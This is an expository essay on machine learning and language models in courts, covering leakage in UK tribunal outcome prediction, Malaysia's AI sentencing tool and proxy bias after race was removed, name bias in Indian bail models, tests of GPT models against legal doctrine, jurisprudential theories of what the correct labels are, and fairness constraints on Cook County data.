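Watson and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from wording alone. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of UK employment tribunals, the same courts that Sójka and colleagues used to study models that are given the judge's identity. Each input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, averaging about 80 words or word fragments. A language model wrote the summaries from the final judgments and was instructed to leave out the result.

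People with legal training reviewed 1,128 test claims, and in 289 of them at least one of two reviewers found wording that still revealed the outcome. Almost all the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the others.

The best classifier was also one of the simplest. It used only three-word phrases, each with a weight for how strongly it pointed to a win, a loss or some other outcome. Its macro-F1 score was 62.3, compared with about 51 for legal experts who saw the same summaries. "Claimant failed to", for example, pointed strongly to a loss. Watson and colleagues then had a language model pick out phrases that seemed to give away the result, which produced a list of 200 out of 5,000. They used the list in three experiments:

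| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, but no suspect ones in the test | 60.9 |
| No suspect phrases in training or the test | 61.6 |

A classifier given only 200 phrases therefore beat the legal experts. It had no information about what happened at work beyond what those phrases implied. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model gets the right answers from a clue that won't be available when someone needs a real prediction.

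In the last row, removing the suspect phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that useful information about the cases remains without them. Some probably does, but the list of phrases is too rough to show how much. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases. They agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53%. Other phrases that reveal the outcome probably stayed in the data, and a retrained classifier could have relied on those instead. The list may also include phrases that don't reveal the outcome. "Unauthorised deduction from" was counted as a clue to a win, but it could simply identify disputes over unpaid wages, which claimants might often win for good reason.

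A stricter test replaces the judgments with documents from before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights that did this, and its models became less accurate. Part of the drop may be because early documents don't contain everything the court later learned. But a model asked to judge a new case would also have only those early documents.

To delete giveaway phrases, researchers must decide which words describe the case and which describe the judge's conclusion. "The claimant failed to provide medical evidence" might be a fact both sides knew before the hearing, or it might be the judge's reason for rejecting a letter that the claimant did provide. The phrase belongs in the input only if it is the former, because otherwise it gives away the answer. To find out which it is, researchers need to check what the claimant filed, and they can rarely see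 that in the UK.

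## The Malaysian sentencing tool and the removal of race from its data

The Chinese, Korean and British models were research projects. Since February 2020, magistrates in Malaysia have used software trained on past sentences to help them sentence real defendants. Its use began in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, where the judiciary developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak government.

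The courts wanted sentencing to be more consistent and faster. Abang Iskandar, the Chief Judge of the two states, told Liew in an interview for *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that judges had sometimes given different sentences for similar offences. The tool recommends a sentence in a few minutes, while a judge needs at least an hour to read the past cases that lawyers submit.

The tool learned from the two states' own cases from 2014 to 2019. It first covered drug possession and rape (The Star, *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing*, 2020). For *Seeing Eye to AI*, Mohd Nizam (2021) interviewed the courts' AI committee, which said it had chosen as inputs the factors that defendants most often raise in drug cases. The model itself is confidential.

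Published lists of the inputs differ. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, lists age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. Liew's list adds gender and gives past acquittals instead of criminal record. The latter is probably a mistake, since an acquittal would be a strange reason to change a sentence.

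### The first two defendants

The first defendant was Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven whom police had caught with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. According to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), the tool recommended 10 months in prison and the magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, gave him 12. She sentenced Christopher Divingson Mainol, aged 26, to the 9 months the tool recommended, although he had 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much as Denis. Denis was already serving a sentence for another drug offence, which may explain why the tool recommended a longer term for him, but his age or job could also have contributed.

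*Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) reports that the recommendation for Denis had a calculated probability of 54.31%. *Bread & Kaya 27* (Foong, 2021) summarises the magistrate's explanation that the tool calculates percentages for a fine and for imprisonment, then recommends whichever is higher. If so, the tool rated a fine almost as likely as prison, and the court received that near-even split as a recommendation of 10 months. But outsiders can't be sure what the number means, and *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts* (Khong and Ho, 2022) could only hypothesise about the percentage and the model's components.

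The magistrate gave a longer sentence than the tool recommended in order to deter others, citing the high rate of drug cases in the area. On appeal, the High Court cut the sentence to 6 months without giving a reason. The courts had adopted the tool to reduce disparity, but in its first case the magistrate's sentence was twice as long as the High Court's.

### From Borneo to Kuala Lumpur

In July 2021 the courts extended the tool to Kuala Lumpur and nearby Shah Alam, on the Malay Peninsula, for 20 common offences including theft, assault and traffic violations. They planned two more phases, ending in April 2022. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the tool's recommendations on the peninsula came from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak.

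That choice could make sentences more uniform across the country, but it also makes the average practice of Borneo's courts the national standard. If those courts had been harsher than Kuala Lumpur's, perhaps because of local worries about drugs, the tool would recommend harsher sentences in Kuala Lumpur too. In one early case in Kuala Lumpur, however, the tool suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for voluntarily causing hurt, and the magistrate imposed 1,800. A single case can't show whether the recommendation was too low for Kuala Lumpur or the magistrate was unusually severe.

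The courts were still gradually introducing the tool across the peninsula in June 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025). In July 2026 Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings and no mandatory AI training for judges. The government is preparing a general AI law. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that the law would require stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, and that the government expects to table it in early 2027. The public proposals that the Blavatnik School of Government reviewed in July didn't mention criminal procedure.

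### What deleting race does

*As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the sentencing algorithm to address concerns about bias. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, wrote in 2020 that such measures were valuable but did not make the system perfect.

Without race as an input, the model must give the same recommendation to two people who differ only in race. But if past sentences depended on race, the model will attribute part of that effect to any remaining proxies, such as occupation or nationality. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size is easy to derive for a linear model. Suppose past sentences followed

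$S = a + bG + kX + e$

where $S$ is the sentence in months, $G$ is 1 for defendants from group 2 and 0 for group 1, and $X$ is 1 for defendants without a job and 0 for the rest. Judges add $b$ months for group 2 and $k$ months for having no job, and $e$ is random variation. Group and job are correlated, so

$G = h + dX + u$

Here $d$ is group 2's share of the jobless minus its share of the employed, and $u$ is the part of group membership that having a job doesn't predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

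$S = (a + bh) + (k + bd)X + (bu + e)$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with $X$, so a model fitted by squared error without the group adds $k + bd$ months for having no job, whereas the judges added only $k$. With more inputs, the formula is the same, except that $d$ is measured with the other inputs held constant.

In an invented example, judges give 10 months to everyone in group 1 and 15 months to everyone in group 2, whether or not they have a job. Of the 100 defendants in each group, 20 in group 1 and 80 in group 2 have no job. Group 2 therefore makes up 80% of the jobless and 20% of the employed, so $d$ is 0.6, and the model adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 months for having no job.

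| Defendants | Number | Judges, months | Model without race, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, with a job | 80 | 10 | 11 |
| Group 1, no job | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Group 2, with a job | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Group 2, no job | 80 | 15 | 14 |
| Group 1 average | 100 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Group 2 average | 100 | 15 | 13.4 |

Deleting race from the data cuts the gap between the groups from 5 months to 1.8. But if the right sentence was 10 months for everyone, the model's sentences are now 4 months too long for jobless people in group 1, whom the judges had sentenced correctly.

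When race is removed from a linear model, the share of the race effect that remains in the gap between the groups' average recommended sentences equals the share of the variation in race that the other inputs explain. In the example, that is 36%, or 1.8 of the 5 months. If jobs and race were unrelated, none of the gap would remain, and the model would recommend 12.5 months for everyone. Adding an input can raise this share but never lower it. The courts' AI committee hopes the tool will eventually consider more factors. That would probably help it match judges' sentences, but it could also let the tool reconstruct more of the race data the developer deleted.

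Apparently nobody has published an audit of what the Malaysian tool learned, so the example shows only how deleting race from the data can fail. If judges in Sabah and Sarawak ignored race, $b$ is zero and other inputs had no race effect to absorb. An auditor would need to know defendants' race to check this, which is a reason to keep it on file even if the model never uses it. Some researchers go further and keep race in the data while they estimate a model, then neutralise it.

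The tool also kept nationality and, according to Liew, gender. It can therefore recommend different sentences for two people who differ only in nationality or gender, without a proxy.

### Hindu and Muslim names in bail documents

A developer can delete race from a table by removing a column, but the text of a court document can reveal a person's background in many places. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on Hindi bail documents from Uttar Pradesh, India. They sampled 10,000 cases, and the court had granted bail in 36% of them. They used the facts and both sides' arguments but left out the judge's summary because it might reveal the result.

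A program reduced each case to five keywords and two categories of crime, and a decision tree learned to predict bail from those seven items. The items did not include the defendant's religion, but some of the keywords were names. Girhepuje and colleagues swapped Hindu and Muslim names and measured how much the predicted probability of refusing bail changed. The average change was 0.237, compared with zero for a model that ignores names. The average was 0.48 for theft, 0.38 for dowry cases, 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs.

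These figures show that names affected the model's predictions but not which community it disadvantaged, so the researchers counted how often a new name reversed a prediction. Across 11 murder cases where the model had predicted that bail would be refused, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. Across three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues conclude that the model was biased towards Hindus in murder cases and against them in dowry cases.

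But Hindu names caused more reversals in both directions, which would also happen if the researchers had tried more of them. The study doesn't give the number of names tried from each community, so its evidence on the direction of bias is weak.

The researchers stress that the results don't show bias in India's courts. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the model had more cases involving Hindus to learn from. A decision tree can also learn chance patterns from a few cases with a particular name. Reducing a case to seven items also discards most of the facts a judge would weigh.

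Deleting the names might not have been enough anyway. One case in the study has the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "cattle". Many Hindus regard cows as sacred, so a charge of cow slaughter is probably a strong sign that the defendant is Muslim even without his name. A developer can't delete the charge as easily, because a court deciding on bail has to know what the person is accused of. (The program also put this case under "murder" and "riots", so the figures for each crime are rough.)

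### Advice that judges may ignore

Malaysian officials defend the tool by saying that judges can reject its advice. In a submission to the UN human rights office, Malaysia called it a "non-binding guideline for judges". Abang Iskandar told Liew that the recommendation might leave out whatever was unique about a case, and that judges' discretion had "never been compromised".

Denis's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, argued that the tool breached the constitution's guarantees of personal liberty and equality, and that seeing its recommendation would influence the court. The magistrate gave the same defence, that the tool was only a guideline, and left the constitutional question to the higher courts. The High Court then decided the appeal without addressing that question.

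Chandran reports that the Khazanah Research Institute looked at drug and rape cases in the two states and found that judges had followed the tool's recommendation in only a third of them. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that magistrates used the tool in over 90% of cases. This is compatible with Khazanah's finding, since a judge can consult the tool and then reject its recommendation.

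But a magistrate who rejects a recommendation can still be influenced by it. If she would have given 6 months but gives 9 after seeing a recommendation of 10, she has rejected the advice but added 3 months because of it. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao, whose proposal for a similar tool Mohd Nizam builds on, expects such predictions to work as a psychological anchor, which is how they would bring judges' sentences closer together. Hamid told Chandran that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its advice without question.

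The one-third figure could also overstate the tool's influence, because some judges who followed it would have chosen the same sentence anyway. The courts could measure the influence by showing judges the recommendations in a random half of cases and comparing the sentences with those in the other half.

Appeals are an uncertain safeguard. In 2025 a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed against a 10-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation. The High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, upheld the sentence, finding that the magistrate had considered everything relevant. Hamid says many lawyers wouldn't appeal.

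### When the advice becomes the data

Under Chiao's proposal, the model would keep learning from new sentences, so that judges' departures from its advice would keep it up to date. There is no public information on whether the Malaysian tool does this, and Chandran couldn't reach Sarawak Information Systems to ask whether it had added to the original data. If a developer retrains such a tool, some of the new labels will be copies of the tool's own earlier advice.

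Suppose a tool recommends $m_0$ months for some offence, while judges deciding on their own would now give $j$ months on average. A share $w$ of judges follow the tool exactly and the others ignore it. If the developer repeatedly retrains the tool on only the latest sentences, its recommendation after $n$ rounds is

$m_n = j + w^n(m_0 - j)$

In a hypothetical case, the tool recommends 12 months and judges deciding on their own would give 8. If a third of judges follow the tool, its recommendation falls to 9.3 months after one update and 8.4 after two. If 90% follow it, the recommendation is still 10.4 months after five updates, and if everyone follows it, the recommendation never changes. Chiao's method of keeping the tool current therefore works best when judges often ignore its recommendations. He would also require judges to give reasons when they depart from a recommendation. This should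 help developers learn why judges disagree, but it also makes following the tool less work than rejecting it.

Even frequent departures won't correct a bias that the independent judges share. The formula also assumes that $j$ stays fixed. A magistrate who has used the tool since joining the bench may have learned from it what a normal sentence is. If so, $j$ drifts toward the tool's figure, and the old recommendation can persist even when judges decide for themselves.

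Retraining also makes the tool's accuracy harder to judge. Mohd Nizam, who supports a similar system for New Zealand, counts a recommendation as accurate if it resembles the sentences human judges give. Once judges see the recommendations, that measure partly reflects how often judges follow them. If judges follow the tool exactly in 90% of cases, it will match at least 90% of new sentences, however bad its advice is.

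A court could get cleaner data if magistrates wrote down their intended sentences before seeing the tool's recommendations, and the developer trained the tool only on those sentences. The court would have to change the procedure used in Denis's case, where the magistrate read him the tool's recommendation before she accepted his guilty plea.

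## Language models scored against legal doctrine

Researchers can also score a model on whether it reaches the outcome required by legal doctrine, meaning existing rules and precedents. This requires cases whose correct answer doesn't depend on what any judge decided. Few real cases have such an answer, so Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and his co-author Shivam Saran used two experiments that other scholars had designed for human judges. In each experiment, changing a few details of the case changes the outcome the law supports.

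### A war-crimes appeal

The first study, *Judge AI*, repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Each participant decided the appeal of a military commander whom a UN tribunal had convicted of aiding another army's war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had aimed his help specifically at the crimes. Participants received either a precedent that required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction, or one that didn't, which supported upholding it. The case materials also described the commander either as regretting the violence and joining a reconciliation commission or as mocking the tribunal.

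GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, decided each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Precedent | Commander | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports the conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
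| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

A formalist judge decides by rules and precedents alone. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own views, and many realists think judges should. *Judge AI* concludes that GPT-4o and the students were formalists, because precedent influenced their decisions, and that the judges were realists, because sympathy influenced theirs.

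GPT-4o was not a very strict formalist, however. It upheld the conviction 76% of the time even when the precedent supported reversal. GPT-4o followed the precedent in 61% of its decisions, the students in about two thirds and the judges in 42%. The precedent wasn't binding, so rejecting it was not necessarily a mistake.

The evidence about the judges is also thin. Only eight reversed the conviction, and six of those had a case with the sympathetic commander and a precedent that supported convicting him. Three of the eight wrote reasons for upholding the conviction, so some of the apparent sympathy may have been carelessness. A judge could also have taken the commander's remorse as evidence of his intent, which would make it legally relevant.

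Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy, it still didn't favour the sympathetic commander, but precedent stopped affecting its decisions. They also asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 (72%) in three of the four combinations and 17 (68%) in the other, whereas the share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100%. Most of the newer models they tested also decided more like students than like judges, though a few responded to sympathy.

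### Kansas or Nebraska

Because few federal judges ever hear a war-crimes appeal, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case instead. The case came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide it. A woman is seriously injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The two friends live in one of these states, but the accident happens in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

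Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court follows a clear rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the friends' shared home state as the correct answer in South Dakota, because its supreme court had chosen the law of the parties' home state in two earlier cases. They also varied which of the friends was more sympathetic.

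GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model when the study began using it, decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the designated answer all 200 times. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic friend.

| Court | Accident in | Designated law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 decisions that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
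| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges did better under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48), though with so few Wyoming cases the difference could be due to chance. Most of the cases behind the 52% figure are from South Dakota, where the correct answer is least certain. South Dakota courts follow the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which tells judges to consider where the injury and the conduct took place, as well as where the parties live. Klerman and Spamann think the state's courts had in effect made it a rule to apply the law of the parties' shared home state. Posner and Saran disagree, and doubt that a judge who chose the accident state's law was necessarily wrong.

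The judges seem to have disliked the cap on damages. They gave the designated answer in 23 of 33 cases when it meant full damages, but in only 9 of 28 when it meant the cap. Posner and Saran think the sample is too small to be sure that the judges had this preference. But *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman 2023) reports some evidence that state and federal courts also favour plaintiffs in real vehicle accident cases. A model trained on those rulings would probably learn to favour plaintiffs too.

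Among the other models tested, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the rest scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4.1 chose the friends' shared home state every time, which earned it a perfect score in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. A model can therefore score well on one kind of case without applying the law. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that a persuasive written opinion doesn't prove that legal reasoning produced it.

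GPT-5 passed a harder test than GPT-4.1 by correctly changing its answer between the two courts. But the test covered only one dispute, and the model received all the relevant law and both sides' arguments. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could completely change how models interpreted a legal text, but Posner and Saran got the same results when they reworded GPT-5's instructions. The judges had no clerks and less time than in a real case.

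### One set of answers, two scores

The table shows how GPT-5 and two very simple models would score on the same cases if a developer used the 61 judges' decisions as training labels.

| Who decides | Agreement with the judges | Agreement with the designated law |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 100% |
| A model that always answers "Nebraska" | 69% | 54% |
| A model that copies the majority of judges in each row of the previous table | 70% | 62% |

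GPT-5 agrees with the judges less often than a model that gives the same answer to every case does, but the judges score worst when measured against doctrine. A developer who used the judges' decisions as training labels would therefore train GPT-5 to follow the law less often. Keeping only the labels that agree with doctrine would mean discarding 29 of the 61.

The model that copies the majority follows the law more often than the judges do, because it leaves out their scattered departures from it, much as the New York bail model did. In three of the four rows, most judges chose the designated law. But in the last row, 17 of 23 judges avoided the cap, so the model would avoid it every time.

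What a model learns from court records also depends on which part of the record its developer uses. Posner thinks language models are formalists because they have learned what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges give in their opinions. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy. A model trained on such opinions would learn the official reasons, while one trained on the outcomes could learn to favour sympathetic defendants. A model trained on both might favour those defendants and then write an opinion that cites only precedent. *Judge AI* says it is hard to imagine a democracy accepting AI judges like that.

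### Law as prediction

The experiments can't show which score is right, because that depends on what law is. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave one answer in an 1897 lecture, "The Path of the Law". He asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about morality but wants to avoid punishment, and so wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes said that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing grander.

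Suppose, as in the invented example near the start, that the right sentence for an offence is 24 months and every judge adds 4 months for defendants from group 2. A lawyer who told a group 2 client to expect 24 months would be giving bad advice. On the strictest reading of Holmes, the law sets the client's sentence at 28 months as long as courts reliably add the extra time. Verdicts are then the right training labels, and a biased verdict is legally wrong only if it differs from what courts usually do. People can still call the bias unjust, but on this reading they are appealing to something other than law.

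Holmes offered this definition mainly as a guide for lawyers advising clients. In the same lecture he complained that judges had failed to recognize their duty to weigh what would benefit society, so he thought they could decide badly. His definition is also little help to a judge on a final court of appeal, who can't find out what the law requires by predicting her own decision.

### Hart's scorer

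The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart built on that difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game. At first the players keep score by applying the scoring rule themselves. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player who disagrees can no longer change the result, so in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer is still supposed to apply the rule and can still get it wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", which has no scoring rule except whatever the scorer chooses.

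On this view, a biased verdict is final but still mistaken. The group 2 defendant serves 28 months, although the law required 24. A model trained only on verdicts learns the courts' habits, including any consistent mistakes.

Hart added that if wrong rulings become frequent and the players keep accepting them, at some point they are playing a different game. His account of rules suggests that a hidden bias couldn't become law in this way, however long it lasted. For Hart, a rule is more than a regular pattern of behaviour, because people also treat it as a standard and criticise those who break it. A hidden bias doesn't meet that condition, since nobody criticises a judge for failing to add 4 months for group 2.

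Judges' dislike of damage caps is different because they defend it openly. Posner and Saran report that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down its state's cap in 2019, after the 61 judges had taken part in the experiment, ruling that it violated the right to a jury trial. The cap would therefore no longer limit damages if the friends' accident happened today. A developer who had used the designated answers as labels would have trained a model on doctrine that was about to change.

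Hart's distinction also matters for models trained on perfect labels. A spectator who predicts every ruling correctly isn't keeping score, because he may be reading the scorer's facial expressions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges on similar grounds in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if a model accurately predicted how a good judge would rule, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts.

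### Dworkin's ideal judge

Ronald Dworkin thought Hart had left too much to judges' discretion. In his 1975 article "Hard Cases" he imagined Hercules, a lawyer "of superhuman skill, learning, patience and acumen", who becomes a judge. Hercules works out the set of principles that best justifies the existing statutes and precedents as a whole, then decides each new case by those principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986) Dworkin describes two tests for such an interpretation. It has to fit the legal record reasonably well, and among the interpretations that fit, it should be the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

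Some past decisions conflict, so no set of principles fits them all, and Hercules also needs a theory of mistakes. A mistaken decision still binds the parties, but it loses its "gravitational force", Dworkin's name for the influence a precedent has on later cases because it is fair to treat like cases alike. Hercules can't dismiss every decision he dislikes, because the more of the record he discards, the less his theory explains.

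This theory is the most useful of the three for choosing training data because it separates a verdict's authority from its value as an example. Hercules could accept that the group 2 defendants' sentences were final and still give the extra 4 months no weight in the next case. Ordinary training, by contrast, gives every label equal weight, whether or not anyone could justify it.

A developer who wanted to follow Hercules would have to decide which verdicts were mistakes. That is easy for a penalty based openly on race, which no court would now defend. It is much harder when doctrine allows a disparity, as in *McCleskey*, because Hercules might decide that the precedent was wrong. Two developers with different politics could build different versions of Hercules that fit the record about equally well. Dworkin accepted that judges would disagree in this way but argued that even hard cases usually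 have a right answer, which would mean that a correct label usually exists even though no one can look it up.

### Whether the judges were wise

Posner doesn't treat GPT-5's perfect score as proof that it judges better than people. Legal realists argue that judges depart from formal rules to avoid unjust or unpopular results, and that this helps the public accept the law. *Judge AI* applies this argument to New York's bail judges, suggesting that they weighed the seriousness of the charge to adapt a narrow statute to the public's concerns. That may be a fair account of their motives, but in the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model's choices also reduced violent crime.

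Posner's other argument is that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as the law students did, and few people think law students would make better judges than professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The resemblance doesn't show that GPT-4o's answer was wrong. Students lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness, but they might be as good as judges, or better, at reading a file and applying a precedent to it. An AI that resembles them on that task could still be a bad judge for other reasons.

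The clearest examples of judges choosing justice over the rule come from the car accident case, where the judges explained their decisions. Two of the three who departed from Wyoming's rule did so to avoid the Kansas cap, and both openly invoked a public policy exception.

In South Dakota, the written reasons point more towards mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designated law there, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened. None of the 17 judges who awarded full damages against the designated law mentioned the cap, though they may have had it in mind, since judges don't always write down what influenced them. Posner and Saran quote one South Dakota opinion as an example of reasonable judgment, but it suggests that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because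 he was in prison there, which their appendix lists as a factual error.

Posner and Saran also tried GPT-4o on this case. It departed from the designated law 21 times, each time avoiding the cap. In 12 of those decisions it made the same mistake about where the friends lived, and in 7 it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. A model can evidently pick up both the judges' confusion and something like their sense of fairness without ever having been a judge.

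The departures from the designated law also went in both directions, which limits how many could have been wise. Of the 29 judges who didn't apply that law, 19 gave the injured woman full damages. The other 10 capped her damages when the designated law would have given her the full amount. If avoiding the cap was the just result, those 10 decisions were unjust as well as contrary to the designated law. A developer who trained a model on all 61 decisions to capture the judges' wisdom would also be training it on those 10.

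### When several answers are lawful

Scoring by doctrine works only where doctrine settles the case. Hart's best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park, clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a bicycle or a child's toy car. He thought that in such borderline cases the law doesn't settle the answer and the judge has to choose. The South Dakota standard may leave judges such a choice. If it does, both Kansas and Nebraska are correct answers, and the judges' score there rises from 46% to 100%.

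Even Dworkin recognized that officials sometimes have a free choice. He compared a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol with one who may take any five. The first sergeant has to use judgment, but he can still get the answer wrong. The second may choose foolishly or unfairly, but any five men he picks will satisfy the order.

When judges sentence within a wide statutory range, the law often doesn't specify a single correct sentence, as with the extortion defendant of 1974. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which includes any severity or leniency the judges shared.

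Checking only that each sentence is lawful would avoid relying on the judges, but it could miss unequal treatment. Suppose the law allows 6 to 24 months for an offence, and a model gives 10 months to everyone in group 1 and 20 months to everyone in group 2 for the same conduct. Every sentence is within the range, so the model scores 100%. The law also forbids judges to give someone a longer sentence because of race, but an auditor couldn't detect this from any single sentence and would have to compare the two groups. The auditor would then find the 10-month gap, but the statute would still allow it to be closed at any length in the range.

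## The Cook County fair-judge model and the standard each correction assumes

An auditor who finds a 10-month gap between two groups' sentences still has to decide how much of it to remove, and whether to shorten one group's sentences, lengthen the other's, or do both. Several research groups have proposed corrections for models trained on biased decisions, and each correction assumes something about what the decisions should have been.

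### A typical judge and three fair ones

In *Identifying biases in legal data*, Sargent and Weber (2021) used public records from the prosecutor's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. They looked at whether defendants in drug and theft cases got a "free bond", meaning release without payment, and whether a plea bargain reduced the charge. For each decision they trained one model to imitate a typical judge, then retrained it under a fairness constraint to represent a fair judge.

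They tried three constraints. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's prediction, $Y$ the actual decision and $A$ the defendant's group, with 1 standing for the lenient outcome. Demographic parity requires the model to predict leniency equally often for both groups:

$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$

Equalized odds requires equal rates among defendants who had the same actual outcome:

$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$

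Equal opportunity requires this only for $y=1$, the defendants who actually received leniency.

The table gives the gaps between groups, in percentage points, for charge reductions in drug cases. The gaps come from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Model | All defendants | Defendants whose charge was reduced | Defendants whose charge was not reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
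| Typical judge | 6.8 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Fair judge, demographic parity | 0.2 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Fair judge, equalized odds | 0.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Fair judge, equal opportunity | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.6 |

The typical judge's bias is 1.4, 6.8 or 12 points, depending on which defendants one compares. Imposing demographic parity almost closed the gap it targets but widened the equal opportunity gap from 1.4 points to 9.1. Imposing equal opportunity, which is supposed to close that 1.4-point gap, tripled it. The standards conflict less for bonds in drug cases, where the three gaps started between 6 and 7 points and every constraint reduced all of them.

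The gap also depends on the kind of model. For bonds in theft cases, the typical judge's overall gap was 10.3 points with logistic regression and 2.6 with a series of small decision trees. In theft cases the four groups (Black and white men and women) had their charges reduced at similar rates, yet the logistic model's predictions differed by 12.1 points. A cutoff can amplify differences when many cases are near 50%, which is probably what happened here.

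Sargent and Weber also balanced the data by randomly discarding cases with the more common outcome until both outcomes were equally frequent. In drug cases, 48.4% of charges were reduced, so this removed only about 3% of the records. Yet the largest gap in the table fell from 12 points to 1.2. A measure that changes tenfold after such a small adjustment isn't reliable enough for judging how biased a court is.

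They concluded that equalized odds with balancing worked best, and suggested that guidelines which equalize false positives could help reduce the punishment of innocent people. But a positive in these models is a lenient outcome, so a false positive means that the model predicted leniency for a defendant who didn't get it, not that the defendant was innocent.

The model's inputs also leave out the defendant's criminal record, which could legitimately explain some of the gaps. They include the title of the offence at the end of the case, which partly reveals whether the charge was reduced. Prosecutors also strongly influence plea bargains, so the "typical judge" in those cases partly reflects what a typical prosecutor does. Sargent and Weber present the work as a way to find bias, and they did not test whether the fair judges' decisions were more accurate.

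### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Some of the conflict is mathematical. Suppose courts release a share $p$ of a group. A model predicts release for a share $t$ of the people the court released and a share $f$ of those it jailed. Then

$\text{share predicted to be released} = tp + f(1-p)$

$\text{share of those predictions that are right} = \dfrac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$

Equalized odds means that $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups. If the base rate $p$ differs between the groups, both expressions generally differ too.

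In an invented example, courts release 50 of 100 defendants in group 1 and 20 of 100 in group 2, with $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 20% for both groups.

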